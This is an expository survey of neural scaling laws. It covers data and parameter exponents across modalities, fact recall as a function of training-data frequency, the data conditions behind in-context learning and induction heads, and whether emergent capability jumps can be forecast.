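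Direct experiments were a better guide. In 2001 Banko and Brill trained programs to choose between easily confused words, using up to a billion words of text, and the error appeared to fall as a power law. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, also cites 2007 work on translation by Brants and colleagues as an earlier case in which more data kept improving results. The broadest evidence came from *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), a Baidu study that used about 50 years of GPU time to test translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In every area the error fell as a power law of the amount of data.

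By the end of 2017, it was safe to forecast that error would fall as a power law in the amount of training data. The effect of model size was less clear. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) notes that nobody had yet quantified it in a way that could predict a larger model's error.

### Whether one could have foreseen the exponent

Hestness and colleagues found that most earlier theories predicted an exponent of 0.5 or 1, while the exponents they measured usually fell between 0.07 and 0.35. For translation from German to English, the best model at each amount of data gave an exponent of 0.128. At that exponent, halving the error would take about 225 times as much data, compared with four times at 0.5. They concluded that exponents had to be found by experiment.

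They also found that better architectures lowered the error without making the curve steeper, while different tasks had different exponents. This was an early hint that the exponent depends more on the data or the task than on the model.

Hilberg's data also give 0.5. This exponent describes how fast uncertainty falls as the context grows, so it corresponds to $\gamma$ in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*. Shannon's readers already knew English, and $N$ was the number of letters they could see in one passage. The refitted Chinchilla data exponent of 0.37 is not far below 0.5, but it measures something different, because it describes a model that has to learn English from its training text.

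That theory also needs $\beta$, the exponent for correlations between tokens. Lin and Tegmark had measured something close to it using mutual information, which is proportional to the square of the correlation when it is weak. So both inputs to the 2026 formula $a_D = \gamma/(2\beta)$ were available in some form before GPT-3, but nobody had the formula.

Even with the formula, the forecast would have been rough. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the formula gives a data exponent of 0.27 to 0.28 using the later values of $\beta$ for tokens in TinyStories and WikiText, and 0.18 using the $\beta$ of 1.4 for characters in Shakespeare. The first result happens to match the original Chinchilla exponent of 0.28, but both results are below the refitted value. A forecaster could not have known which $\beta$ to use, and halving the excess loss takes about 12 times as much text if the exponent is 0.28 and 47 times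 as much if it is 0.18.

Zipf's law would not have helped, since word frequencies alone give an exponent close to zero in Hutter's model. Dębowski derived scaling laws from Zipf's law only in December 2025, when the curves were already known.

### Ranking kinds of data by exponent

The study by Henighan and colleagues, published a few months after GPT-3, is the best available test of whether a developer comparing exponents in 2020 would have chosen language as the kind of data to scale up. They trained similar transformers on images, video and mathematics problems, and took the results for text from the GPT-3 family.

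| Data | Loss floor | Parameter exponent $a_N$ | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | none fitted | 0.070 | 0.048 |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.12 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Video, 16 frames | 1.01 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The floors come from the fits for model size. Text is last in both exponent columns. Halving the excess loss on video would take 16 to 32 times as many parameters, while halving the loss on text would take about 20,000 times as many. A developer who trusted this ranking would have chosen to model video or tiny photographs instead of text.

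The ranking does not compare text fairly with the other rows, because only the text exponent comes from a fit without a floor. Replacing 0.070 with the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.35 moves text from last place to first, but nobody had that number in 2020, and it comes from a different set of models. The ranking is a weak basis for deciding what to build because it reverses when the fitting formula changes.

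The exponent also depends on how one represents the data. For images, it falls from 0.24 to 0.13 when the resolution rises from 8 × 8 to 32 × 32 pixels, a drop as large as the gap between video and the larger images. Images therefore have no single exponent to compare with a single exponent for text.

The fitted floors raise further doubts. A mathematics problem has one correct answer, so the true entropy is zero, yet the fits gave a floor of 0.28 for model size and 0.14 for compute. This is probably because the test problems were harder than those in training, so the models would keep making mistakes even after learning the training problems perfectly.

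A model with a low excess loss can also be of little practical use. Models with about a billion parameters came within a few nats (units of information, each about 1.44 bits) of the estimated minimum loss for a whole 8 × 8 image. This made them nearly perfect models of blurry 64-pixel images. Similarly, transformers can follow a smooth scaling law on random walks without learning anything useful.

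### From low loss to translation and arithmetic

The exponents in the table describe how well each model predicts new data of the kind it was trained on. The mathematics models, for example, were both trained and tested on mathematics problems. GPT-3 was surprising because training on general text produced skills that nobody had trained it on as separate tasks, and an exponent for average loss contains no information about such transfer.

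Henighan and colleagues studied this transfer by asking GPT-3 models of different sizes for the product of 6 and 4. The smallest gave more probability to small numbers close to those in the question. Larger ones gave more probability to multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest chose 24 with high probability. When asked for the first and second presidents of the United States, medium-sized models tended to answer George Washington both times, and only larger models got both right. The loss on the correct answers improved smoothly with size. But these results came from models that already existed, and the exponent of 0.070 did not indicate how large a model had to be to multiply.

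Transfer also occurs in image models. Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned models trained to generate 32 × 32 images so that they could classify photographs. The classification error kept falling as a power law of model size, even where the generative loss was close to its lower limit. A forecaster who looked only at the generative loss would have concluded that larger models would be little better.

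Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, draw a related distinction between the claim that error falls as a power of compute, which can be tested and could have proved false, and the claim that new abilities appear as error falls. They argue that the second claim cannot be tested in the same way because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when.

Some people did expect scale to produce abilities. In 2011 Collobert and colleagues noted that human readers outperformed simple statistical models of English by only about 0.2 bits per character. They asked whether a model could learn grammar and "the nature of the world" by closing that gap. Language models later did something very close to this, but Collobert and colleagues only raised the possibility and did not estimate the data or model size required. OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever later said that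 what had been missing was the conviction that existing methods would work with enough data and compute. Few researchers had that conviction, and according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), most were looking for better architectures before the 2020s.

Branwen's essay sets out the argument behind that conviction. A model that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits for each. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5 bits, and learning to spell brings it to between 3 and 4. At around 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. Human readers reach about 0.7, and the gap between 2 and 0.7 consists of everything that people understand and the model does not. Choosing "he" or "she" at random in a sentence where the right answer is obvious adds less than 0.02 bits per character. Mistakes about whether someone in a story is still alive add even less on average, because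 they are rare.

This explains how a small drop in loss could bring a large gain in understanding, and why the loss curve is a poor guide to particular abilities, since many of them barely affect the average loss. Before GPT-3, Branwen had doubts about the argument. Branwen worried that learning these subtle facts might require more text than exists, or that models might go on memorising surface details. Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that the abilities would appear where they did, and could not say what the next models would learn.

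### Why text came before video

Branwen's argument also applies to video. A model that predicted every frame perfectly would have to understand physics and human behaviour, and a camera records many things that nobody writes down. So the argument cannot explain why text succeeded first.

Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher, offers an explanation in the 2025 essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave*. The title refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on a wall. According to one reader's notes, the essay argues that a language model copies text, a product of human thinking, and so reconstructs the mind from its shadow on the internet. A video model learns from camera footage, so it would have to work out from raw observations the concepts that writers have already put into words.

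An older measurement by Henighan and colleagues is consistent with this. Their models extracted about 8 nats of information about a 32 × 32 image from its caption, while the estimated floor for web photographs of that size is about 6,800 nats. What people would say about a picture may therefore be about a thousandth of the information in its pixels. A model trained on pixels lowers its loss far more by getting textures right than by recognising what is happening. The 8-nat figure is probably too low, since the models were small and many captions had little to do with their images, but even if the true figure were ten times higher, the share would be close to 1%.

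Levine's explanation came five years after GPT-3, and it is incomplete. Music is also a product of human minds, but nobody expects a model trained on Bach to answer questions about history. The difference is presumably that text describes the world and often gives the steps of an argument. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* describes a rival theory that language mirrors the structure of reality and a model learns about the world by predicting text. The two explanations are hard to separate because most writing records both the world and someone's thoughts about it.

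A more practical objection is that video and text were never compared fairly. The video models of Henighan and colleagues learned from about 700,000 clips totalling about 100 hours, so the average clip lasted half a second. Scaling could not have taught them how a conversation or a repair unfolds. Perhaps text came first mainly because it has more useful content per token, and so takes less compute to learn from.

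### Video and multimodal models since then

Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, are more optimistic about video. They point out that the internet has plenty of both text and video, and that models can be trained by prediction on either. Video also captures physical details that are hard to put into words. Yet by then language models had changed many kinds of work, while video generation was still used mainly for entertainment.

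Investment in video has grown since. Quartz describes several "world models", which generate environments that a user or an AI agent can explore. They include Genie 3, from Google DeepMind, and Marble, from Fei-Fei Li's World Labs. Quartz still calls the approach a side bet, because most of the money goes to language models.

Other researchers are combining the two. In 2026, The Decoder reported on a team from Meta and New York University that trained models from scratch on text, captioned images and video with recorded actions. The team uses the same image of Plato's cave and calls text a lossy compression of reality. It also added other data because high-quality text is running out.

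These mixed models cannot show whether video alone would have been enough, because they also learn from text. A direct test would be to train two models with equal compute, one on text and the other on video without speech, captions or visible writing, and then compare them on problems that need no words, such as planning how to move objects around a room. Levine's explanation implies that the video model would reason less well even if its excess loss fell faster. If the compute that video requires was the main obstacle, the video model's disadvantage should shrink as both models get more compute.

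## Predicting single abilities from how often the data call for them

Knowing a single fact, such as Dante's birthplace, hardly affects a model's average loss. But researchers can count the passages in the training text that a model could learn the fact from, and compare that count with the model's accuracy on questions about it. The quanta model gives a reason to expect the two to be related, since it assumes that a model learns a skill after training on enough examples of it.

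### Recalling facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For a question about Dante's birthplace, a document was relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. They then tested BLOOM, an open family of models whose training text is public. The largest model, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000.

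A document can mention both names without stating the fact. In a sample of 300 relevant documents that the team read, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some useful information. Counting pairs of names still predicted accuracy better than counting single names. For pairs that appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning either name alone did not correlate with accuracy.

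Rare facts might also be harder for some other reason. Human annotators did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, but they could read the background text, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how hard the facts are to remember. For a more direct test, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a web collection named C4, deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions (about 30% of the collection), and trained the model again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents and barely changed on those with few, which the first model had rarely answered correctly.

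This is good evidence that the documents cause the ability, but deleting all of them cannot show the shape of the curve, such as how much a model gains when their number rises from 10 to 100. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) comes closer to measuring the curve by inserting invented facts, which the models could not have learned elsewhere, into the training text of 360-million-parameter models at controlled frequencies. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at about 1,000. The paper suggests that studies of natural text find slower learning partly because they count documents that mention the right names without stating the fact.

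Open training data have made such counts easier to obtain. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) indexes the complete training text of the OLMo 3 models, so anyone can look up how often a name occurs. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that the logarithm of a fact's frequency predicts recall in earlier OLMo models across many languages, even early in training. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a Pythia model's accuracy rose with the frequency of both the person or thing asked about and the name the question used for it.

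*LMEnt* (2025), which tracks facts through training, reports that models forget some facts that appear more than 1,000 times in the training data and learn some that appear at most 10 times. A count is therefore a much better predictor of the share of similar facts a model will know than of whether it will know a particular one.

### How large a model would need to be

Larger models recall rare facts better. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated this trend and estimated that a model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match human accuracy, although their introduction gives $10^{15}$ as an example of the scale required. Both figures are at least thousands of times the size of the largest model they tested.

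Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, fitted size and frequency together. They asked each of 16 open models for 10 scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. The fitted score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = 1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, and $S$ is the number of works on the topic in a public index of research. Under this formula, having ten times as many works on a topic helps about as much as doubling the number of parameters.

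The largest model Smith and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works. They estimate that scoring 0.90 on the second topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, though their rounded constants give closer to 33 trillion. Both figures are far below those of Kandpal and colleagues. The two tests are different, but the gap is still a reason not to rely heavily on either group's extrapolation.

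The formula also leaves 40% of the variation in scores unexplained. Smith and colleagues had no access to the models' training data, so $S$ is only a stand-in for it.

These forecasts apply to a model that answers from memory. When Kandpal and colleagues let models read paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, accuracy improved for facts of every frequency, and most for rare ones. A developer who cares about rare facts may do better to add a search tool than more parameters.

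### A forecast for a fact that appears 10 times

Suppose a developer wants to know how much more text a model needs to learn a fact that appears in only 10 sentences. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, provide a suitable curve. They trained eight models on the same five billion tokens of Wikipedia and counted the sentences that mention both of the names in each fact. The fitted probability that a model picks the right answer from a list is

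$$F(x) = 1 - \frac{0.88}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}$$

where $x$ is the number of sentences and $\alpha$ depends on the model. The best model, which has 360 million parameters and follows the LLaMA design, has an $\alpha$ of 0.12. For $x = 10$, the denominator is $11^{0.12}$, or 1.33, so the expected accuracy is 34%. To find the number of sentences needed for 50%, we solve

$$1 + x = \left(\frac{0.88}{0.5}\right)^{1/0.12} \approx 111$$

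The same calculation gives the other rows below.

| Expected accuracy | Sentences needed | Multiple of the original 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 10 | 1 |
| 50% | 110 | 11 |
| 60% | 710 | 71 |
| 80% | 230,000 | 23,000 |

A developer can easily write 100 more sentences about this one fact. If the developer instead adds more text of the same general kind, the whole collection has to grow from 5 billion tokens to 55 billion to reach the same count. Collecting text from a different part of the web may not help much. Kandpal and colleagues compared five text collections and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between their document counts, so facts that are rare in one are usually rare in the others.

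The lower rows of the table are probably too pessimistic. On facts that appeared in at least 1,024 sentences, the model's accuracy was 85%, but the curve predicts only 62% at 1,024 and doesn't reach 85% until a fact has appeared millions of times. The experiment with invented facts also suggests that learning is nearly complete after about 1,000 exposures.

The forecast also assumes that, as one fact appears more often, accuracy on it would follow a curve that comes from comparing different facts. The curve also changes with the model and the test. BLOOM's accuracy rises by about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents, so a 16-point gain, like the one from 34% to 50%, would take about 40 times as many documents rather than 11 times as many sentences.

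### Arithmetic with common and rare numbers

A model that has learned a general method for multiplication should multiply rare numbers as accurately as numbers that are common in its training text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues tested this in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model trained on The Pile. They showed it a few solved examples, then asked it to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. They compared its accuracy on problems whose first number was among the most common tenth with its accuracy on problems whose first number was among the least common tenth.

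With two examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of the multiplications right on average, and the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers was 78 percentage points. For addition, average accuracy was 88% and the gap was 17 points. GPT-J's accuracy was over 20 points higher on multiplications that began with 24 than on those that began with 23.

But common numbers also tend to be easy ones, and Razeghi and colleagues made no causal claim. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that small integers and round numbers dominate ordinary text, and multiplying by 2 or 10 is easier than multiplying by 87. Each tenth contained only about ten numbers, so a few easy ones could account for much of the gap. Even the rare numbers appeared millions of times, which makes a simple lack of exposure a less plausible explanation.

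Another task was to convert decades into years, which only requires adding a zero. With 16 examples in the prompt, GPT-J got every conversion right, so frequency no longer mattered. The model may have learned the rule, or the task may have been too easy for frequency to make a difference.

Comparing the same kind of arithmetic in different notations separates the two causes somewhat better. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that the median accuracy of 13 models was 87% with digits, 36% with English words, 18% with Spanish words and 7% with Italian words. Models probably see far more arithmetic in digits than in Italian words, so these results are consistent with an effect of exposure. However, models were more accurate with English words when they used more of the same internal units for English words and digits, and counting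 examples in the training text would not reveal this overlap.

Errors can also have causes that a developer can fix without new data. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) found that imprecise number embeddings explain a large part of a model's mistakes in elementary arithmetic. Adjusting the embeddings to fit a regular pattern reduced the mistakes, although the counts in the training text stayed the same.

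### Recognising objects in images

CLIP models learn to match images with captions and can then classify photographs into categories without further training. Researchers often call this "zero-shot" recognition, as if the categories were new to the model. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as kinds of animal, appeared in five training datasets. An example counted only if the concept was in both the image and its caption. The study covered 10 CLIP models and 24 models that generate images from text.

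Average performance rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples of a concept. If raising accuracy by 10 points takes ten times as many examples, raising it by 20 points takes a hundred times as many. Udandarao and colleagues call this an exponential need for data. The line must eventually flatten, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

Near-copies of test images in the training data are an unlikely explanation for why models do better on frequent concepts. From a collection of 200 million training images, the team removed the 50 million most similar to the test images. Accuracy fell substantially, but the straight line remained. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial images with a different mix of concepts. However, these controls don't show that rare concepts are as easy to recognise as common ones.

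The team then built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including the wormsnake and eggnog. CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test. The gap was smaller for the more capable models, so a curve fitted to small models would underestimate how well large ones recognise rare things.

### Combinations that the data do not contain

Counting how often single concepts appear does not fully predict performance on tasks that combine them. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) tests CLIP on artificial images that each contain a pair of concepts. Accuracy varied by 18 points and had a correlation of 0.99 with how much more often the two concepts appeared together in the training captions than they would by chance. A model may therefore recognise an object well in its usual surroundings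 but less well beside something unexpected.

Pair counts are also not enough on their own, because models can handle some combinations they have never seen. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) selects test images whose objects never appeared together in training. Every such combination has a count of zero, so pair counts cannot predict which ones a model will recognise, but the frequencies of the separate objects still predicted performance.

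A forecaster can use both kinds of count for two objects in a picture. A task that combines ten skills is much harder to forecast, because almost every combination will be missing from the data, and nobody has a general rule for predicting accuracy on the task from how often each skill appears.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. The number of training examples of a task cannot explain this ability when the task is new. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for properties of the training data that produce it.

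The experiment used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. A small transformer was given eight drawings, each followed by a numerical label, and was trained to predict the label of a ninth. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could succeed by memorising the labels in its weights.

In some of the training sequences, called "bursty", the character in the ninth drawing had already appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could also find its label in the sequence. Another character also appeared three times, so choosing the most common label would not work. The characters in the remaining sequences were random.

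After training, the experimenters tested the model on two characters that were not in its training data. They labelled the characters 0 and 1 at random and included four labelled examples of each in the prompt, so the model could learn the labels only from the prompt. Models trained on a larger share of bursty sequences did better on this test and worse at recalling memorised labels. Raising the number of characters in training from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same two effects. In-context learning required both bursty sequences and a large number of rare characters.

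In the experiments on bursts, every character was equally common overall, whatever the share of bursty sequences. A table of counts would therefore look the same for a training set that produced in-context learning and for one that did not. The training sets differed in how likely a character was to return soon after it had appeared. Text is also bursty. A rare surname may appear 50 times in one chapter of a novel and nowhere else in a library. Shuffling all the sentences in the library would scatter the surname without changing the count of any word.

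When character frequencies followed Zipf's law about as steeply as word frequencies do, the same model could learn from the prompt and also remember the labels of common characters. When all characters were equally common, it only learned from the prompt, so in-context learning does not need a Zipfian distribution. Making the frequencies more unequal weakened in-context learning, and with very unequal ones the model mostly memorised. The result for word-like frequencies may help explain why language models can do both, though Chan and colleagues note that the best balance could differ under other training conditions.

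Recurrent networks of the same size, trained on the same sequences, never learned from the prompt, so a forecast based on burstiness also has to specify the architecture.

### Measuring the arrangement of text

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, replaced burstiness with two quantities measurable in text. Induction heads are parts of a transformer that copy earlier patterns. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared and the word "Ada" returns, an induction head raises the probability of "Lovelace". The first quantity is how often a token returns in this way, as a share of all tokens, and the second is how reliably the same token follows it again.

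The team trained 60 small models on artificial text with different values of the two. Induction heads formed when reliability was above roughly

$$0.156 \times (\text{frequency})^{-0.378}$$

If 10% of tokens are repeats of earlier ones, the token that followed the earlier occurrence must follow again about 37% of the time for the heads to form. If only 1% are repeats, it must follow about 89% of the time. Here too, the number of repeated pairs doesn't determine whether the heads form. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 gives as many repeated pairs as a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1, but the heads formed only in the first case. A Zipfian distribution made a difference only near the boundary between the conditions where the heads form and those where they don't.

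This is close to a usable forecast, because one can measure both quantities before training. But the boundary comes from two-layer models with a context of 64 tokens, and copying a pair is much simpler than inferring a rule. Aoyama and colleagues cite other research that attributes learning from examples mainly to a different set of attention heads.

A comparison of very different data shows how much remains unexplained. In *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities*, Breslow, Han and colleagues (2026) gave models the same 100 puzzles in different forms. Each puzzle was a rule for changing a string of eight binary digits, such as reversing it. They wrote the digits as two of the four DNA letters for a genome model and as two colours for an image model. They compared accuracy after correct examples with accuracy after examples with shuffled answers.

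Correct examples helped models of language, genomes, proteins, images, time series and integer sequences by 10 to 31 percentage points. They didn't help a chess model, and they helped a piano-music model by only about 1 point. Music contains repeated patterns, so repetition alone seems a poor predictor of in-context learning. But the chess and music models had only about 50 million parameters, and Breslow and colleagues note that writing the puzzles differently might have worked better. They conclude that no existing framework predicts which kinds of data will produce in-context learning, or at what scale.

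### Knowing what to count

For a fact such as Dante's birthplace, the question itself identifies the names to search for, but it is less clear what to count for a broader ability. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) examines when models become able to apply a criterion from its name alone, and whether they acquire criteria with common names sooner. The researchers fixed their method before collecting the name counts from Dolma, a public training collection. Models tended to acquire criteria with common names sooner in some subject areas and later in others. The researchers suggest that the count was too crude, because the words in a criterion's name often appear in text unrelated to the criterion.

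A failed forecast of this kind is hard to interpret because frequency may not matter for the ability, or the researchers may have counted the wrong thing. Trying many statistics until one correlates with accuracy would not show which is true, since some will correlate by chance. The statistic has to come from a theory of how the model performs the task, or from earlier models that already have the ability.

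In-context learning is an example of the second route. Chan and colleagues identified bursts as a cause two years after GPT-3 showed the ability. In 2019, someone with the same text could have measured how often rare words recur within a page, but would have had no reason to predict from the result that models would learn new tasks from their prompts.

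## Forecasting sudden jumps in capability

A capability jump is a steep rise in success at a task over a short range of model scale or training time. Jumps are hard to forecast because models before the jump may all score at chance level, so their scores do not show whether or where the rise will begin. Researchers often call capabilities that jump in this way emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and collects dozens of examples.

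On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations of training compute, and then did far better. Google's LaMDA models improved sharply on the same test only at about five times that compute. So the task alone does not determine where a jump occurs, and Wei and colleagues noted that better training data might make it occur at a smaller scale.

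The Word in Context test, in which a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is another example of how a forecast can fail. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the cause might be its architecture, which processes text only from left to right. Google's PaLM, which also processes text this way, later did better than chance with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's compute. The task had needed more scale rather than a new architecture, but GPT-3's scores gave no sign of this.

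### All-or-nothing scoring

Many jumps may come from the way researchers score answers, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Suppose an answer has $L$ steps, a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and mistakes at different steps are independent. If only a fully correct answer counts, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p^L$$

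The table applies this to a ten-step answer. The last column assumes that the loss per step, $-\ln p$, falls as a power of model size with the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.35.

| Accuracy per step | Ten-step answers fully right | Parameters, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 80% | 11% | 25 |
| 90% | 35% | 220 |
| 95% | 60% | 1,700 |
| 99% | 90% | 180,000 |

When accuracy per step rises from 80% to 95%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 11% to 60%. A small test makes the rise look more abrupt. At 50% accuracy per step, a model has about an 82% chance of getting every question wrong on a 200-question test and seeming to lack the ability completely. Scoring can explain why the curve bends upward, but the rise isn't instantaneous, since going from 11% to 60% in this example takes nearly 70 times as many parameters.

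Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, scores for the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the reported jumps appeared under just two scoring rules. One rule requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option.

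This helps forecasters, who can measure accuracy per step in small models and extrapolate it. But the jump still matters to users. If a program fails whenever one line is wrong, a developer needs to know when models will write the whole program correctly.

Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved even in small models that scored near chance. They argued that this improvement could not be used to predict where the scores would start to rise. They also pointed out that jumps occur on classification tasks, where a model gives a single answer instead of a series of steps that must all be correct.

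### Thresholds in the loss

Some jumps remain when the score is continuous. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss had about the same scores on 12 tests, regardless of their size or the amount of training text.

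On eight tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered school and professional examinations and mathematical word problems in both languages, the models stayed near chance until the loss reached about 2.2. For the two examination tests, Du and colleagues also measured the probability the models gave the correct option. This probability stayed flat until the loss reached the same threshold, then rose as the loss fell further.

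A second continuous measure, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. A model that knows nothing about a four-option question can score 0.75 by giving each option 25%. Scores before the threshold got no better than 0.75, so the models were learning to spread their guesses evenly rather than to answer the questions.

If a threshold $\eta$ were known in advance, the scaling law would turn it into a model size. With unlimited data,

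$$N = \left(\frac{A}{\eta - E}\right)^{1/a_N}$$

With the refitted Chinchilla constants, reaching a loss threshold of 2.0 requires roughly 7 billion parameters, 1.9 requires 70 billion, and 1.85 requires a trillion. Small errors in the threshold or the loss floor therefore cause very large errors in the predicted model size when the two are close.

Du and colleagues found the loss threshold of 2.2 only because some of their models had crossed it. The number depends on the tokenizer and the mixture of text, so it does not apply to other models. It also can't be used to predict what will happen at lower losses, and they caution that larger models may not reach any new thresholds.

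Jumps also occur during the training of a single model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all. It cites sharp changes in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations.

Chance affects the timing of these changes. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines Pythia models that differ in their random starting weights. At smaller sizes, some versions learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers and others never did. All ten versions learned the task at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing could still vary between versions. A statistic of the training text cannot predict such differences between models trained on the same text. At best,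 it can predict the average time at which they learn the task or the chance that they learn it at all.

### When a rare skill should appear

The quanta model of Michaud and colleagues predicts jumps directly, because it assumes that a model either has a skill or lacks it. A skill that appears in a share $p$ of tokens and takes $\tau$ examples to learn should appear after $D = \tau/p$ tokens. If the skill is used once in a billion tokens and needs 1,000 examples, that is

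$$D = \frac{1{,}000}{10^{-9}} = 10^{12}$$

or a trillion tokens. A task that needs several skills has to wait for the rarest one, so a model's score on it could stay flat while the model was learning all the others.

The best test of this prediction is the artificial task with 500 known subtasks, where learning time was proportional to frequency to the power $-0.81$ instead of the predicted $-1$. The difference matters for extrapolation. If a skill used once in a million tokens appears after a billion tokens, the quanta model predicts that a skill 1,000 times rarer will appear after a trillion tokens, while the measured power predicts about 270 billion.

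The inputs to a forecast are much less certain for natural language. A forecaster needs to know which skills a task requires, how often each appears in the training text, and how many examples each takes to learn. Nobody knows, for example, which passages teach a model to check a proof. Michaud and colleagues' clustering method can identify skills only after a model has learned them, which is too late for a forecast.

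It is also risky to assume that a skill needs as many examples as other skills did. If other skills needed 1,000 examples, a forecaster would expect a skill used once in a billion tokens to appear at a trillion tokens. But it would appear at 300 billion if 300 examples were enough, or at 10 trillion if it needed 10,000.

### How many skills a model can combine

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, do without a list of skills. They assume that understanding a passage requires a fixed number of skills, drawn at random from a large set, and that multiple-choice questions can test this understanding. For example, to understand a sentence about councillors who refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", a reader must work out who "they" are, which takes grammar, a grasp of cause and effect, and some knowledge of politics. Arora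 and Goyal also assume that a model's mistakes on the questions closely track its excess loss.

Because each passage uses a random set of skills, mistakes on a small share of passages cannot involve most skills too often. Arora and Goyal use this to prove a minimum level of competence for most skills, given the overall share of passages with mistakes. They then extend the result to combinations of skills.

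Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of passages, and further scaling reduces this to 5%. If we join the passages in pairs, at most 10% of the joined passages contain a mistake. This is no higher than the smaller model's error rate on single passages, but each joined passage contains twice as many skills. The original proof therefore applies again with pairs of skills as the units, and the larger model has the same guarantee for pairs of skills that the smaller model had for single skills.

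Halving the excess loss therefore doubles the number of skills the guarantee covers. With the original Chinchilla exponents, this takes about ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, or about a hundred times the compute. With the refitted exponents, it takes about 49 times the compute.

Arora and Goyal give an example with 10,000 basic skills. If a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at single skills, then a larger one trained on 10 trillion should be about as good at most combinations of eight. There are $10^{32}$ ordered combinations, so the larger model cannot have seen most of them in training. A model may therefore not need examples of every combination, which would address the problem with counting skills when a task combines many of them.

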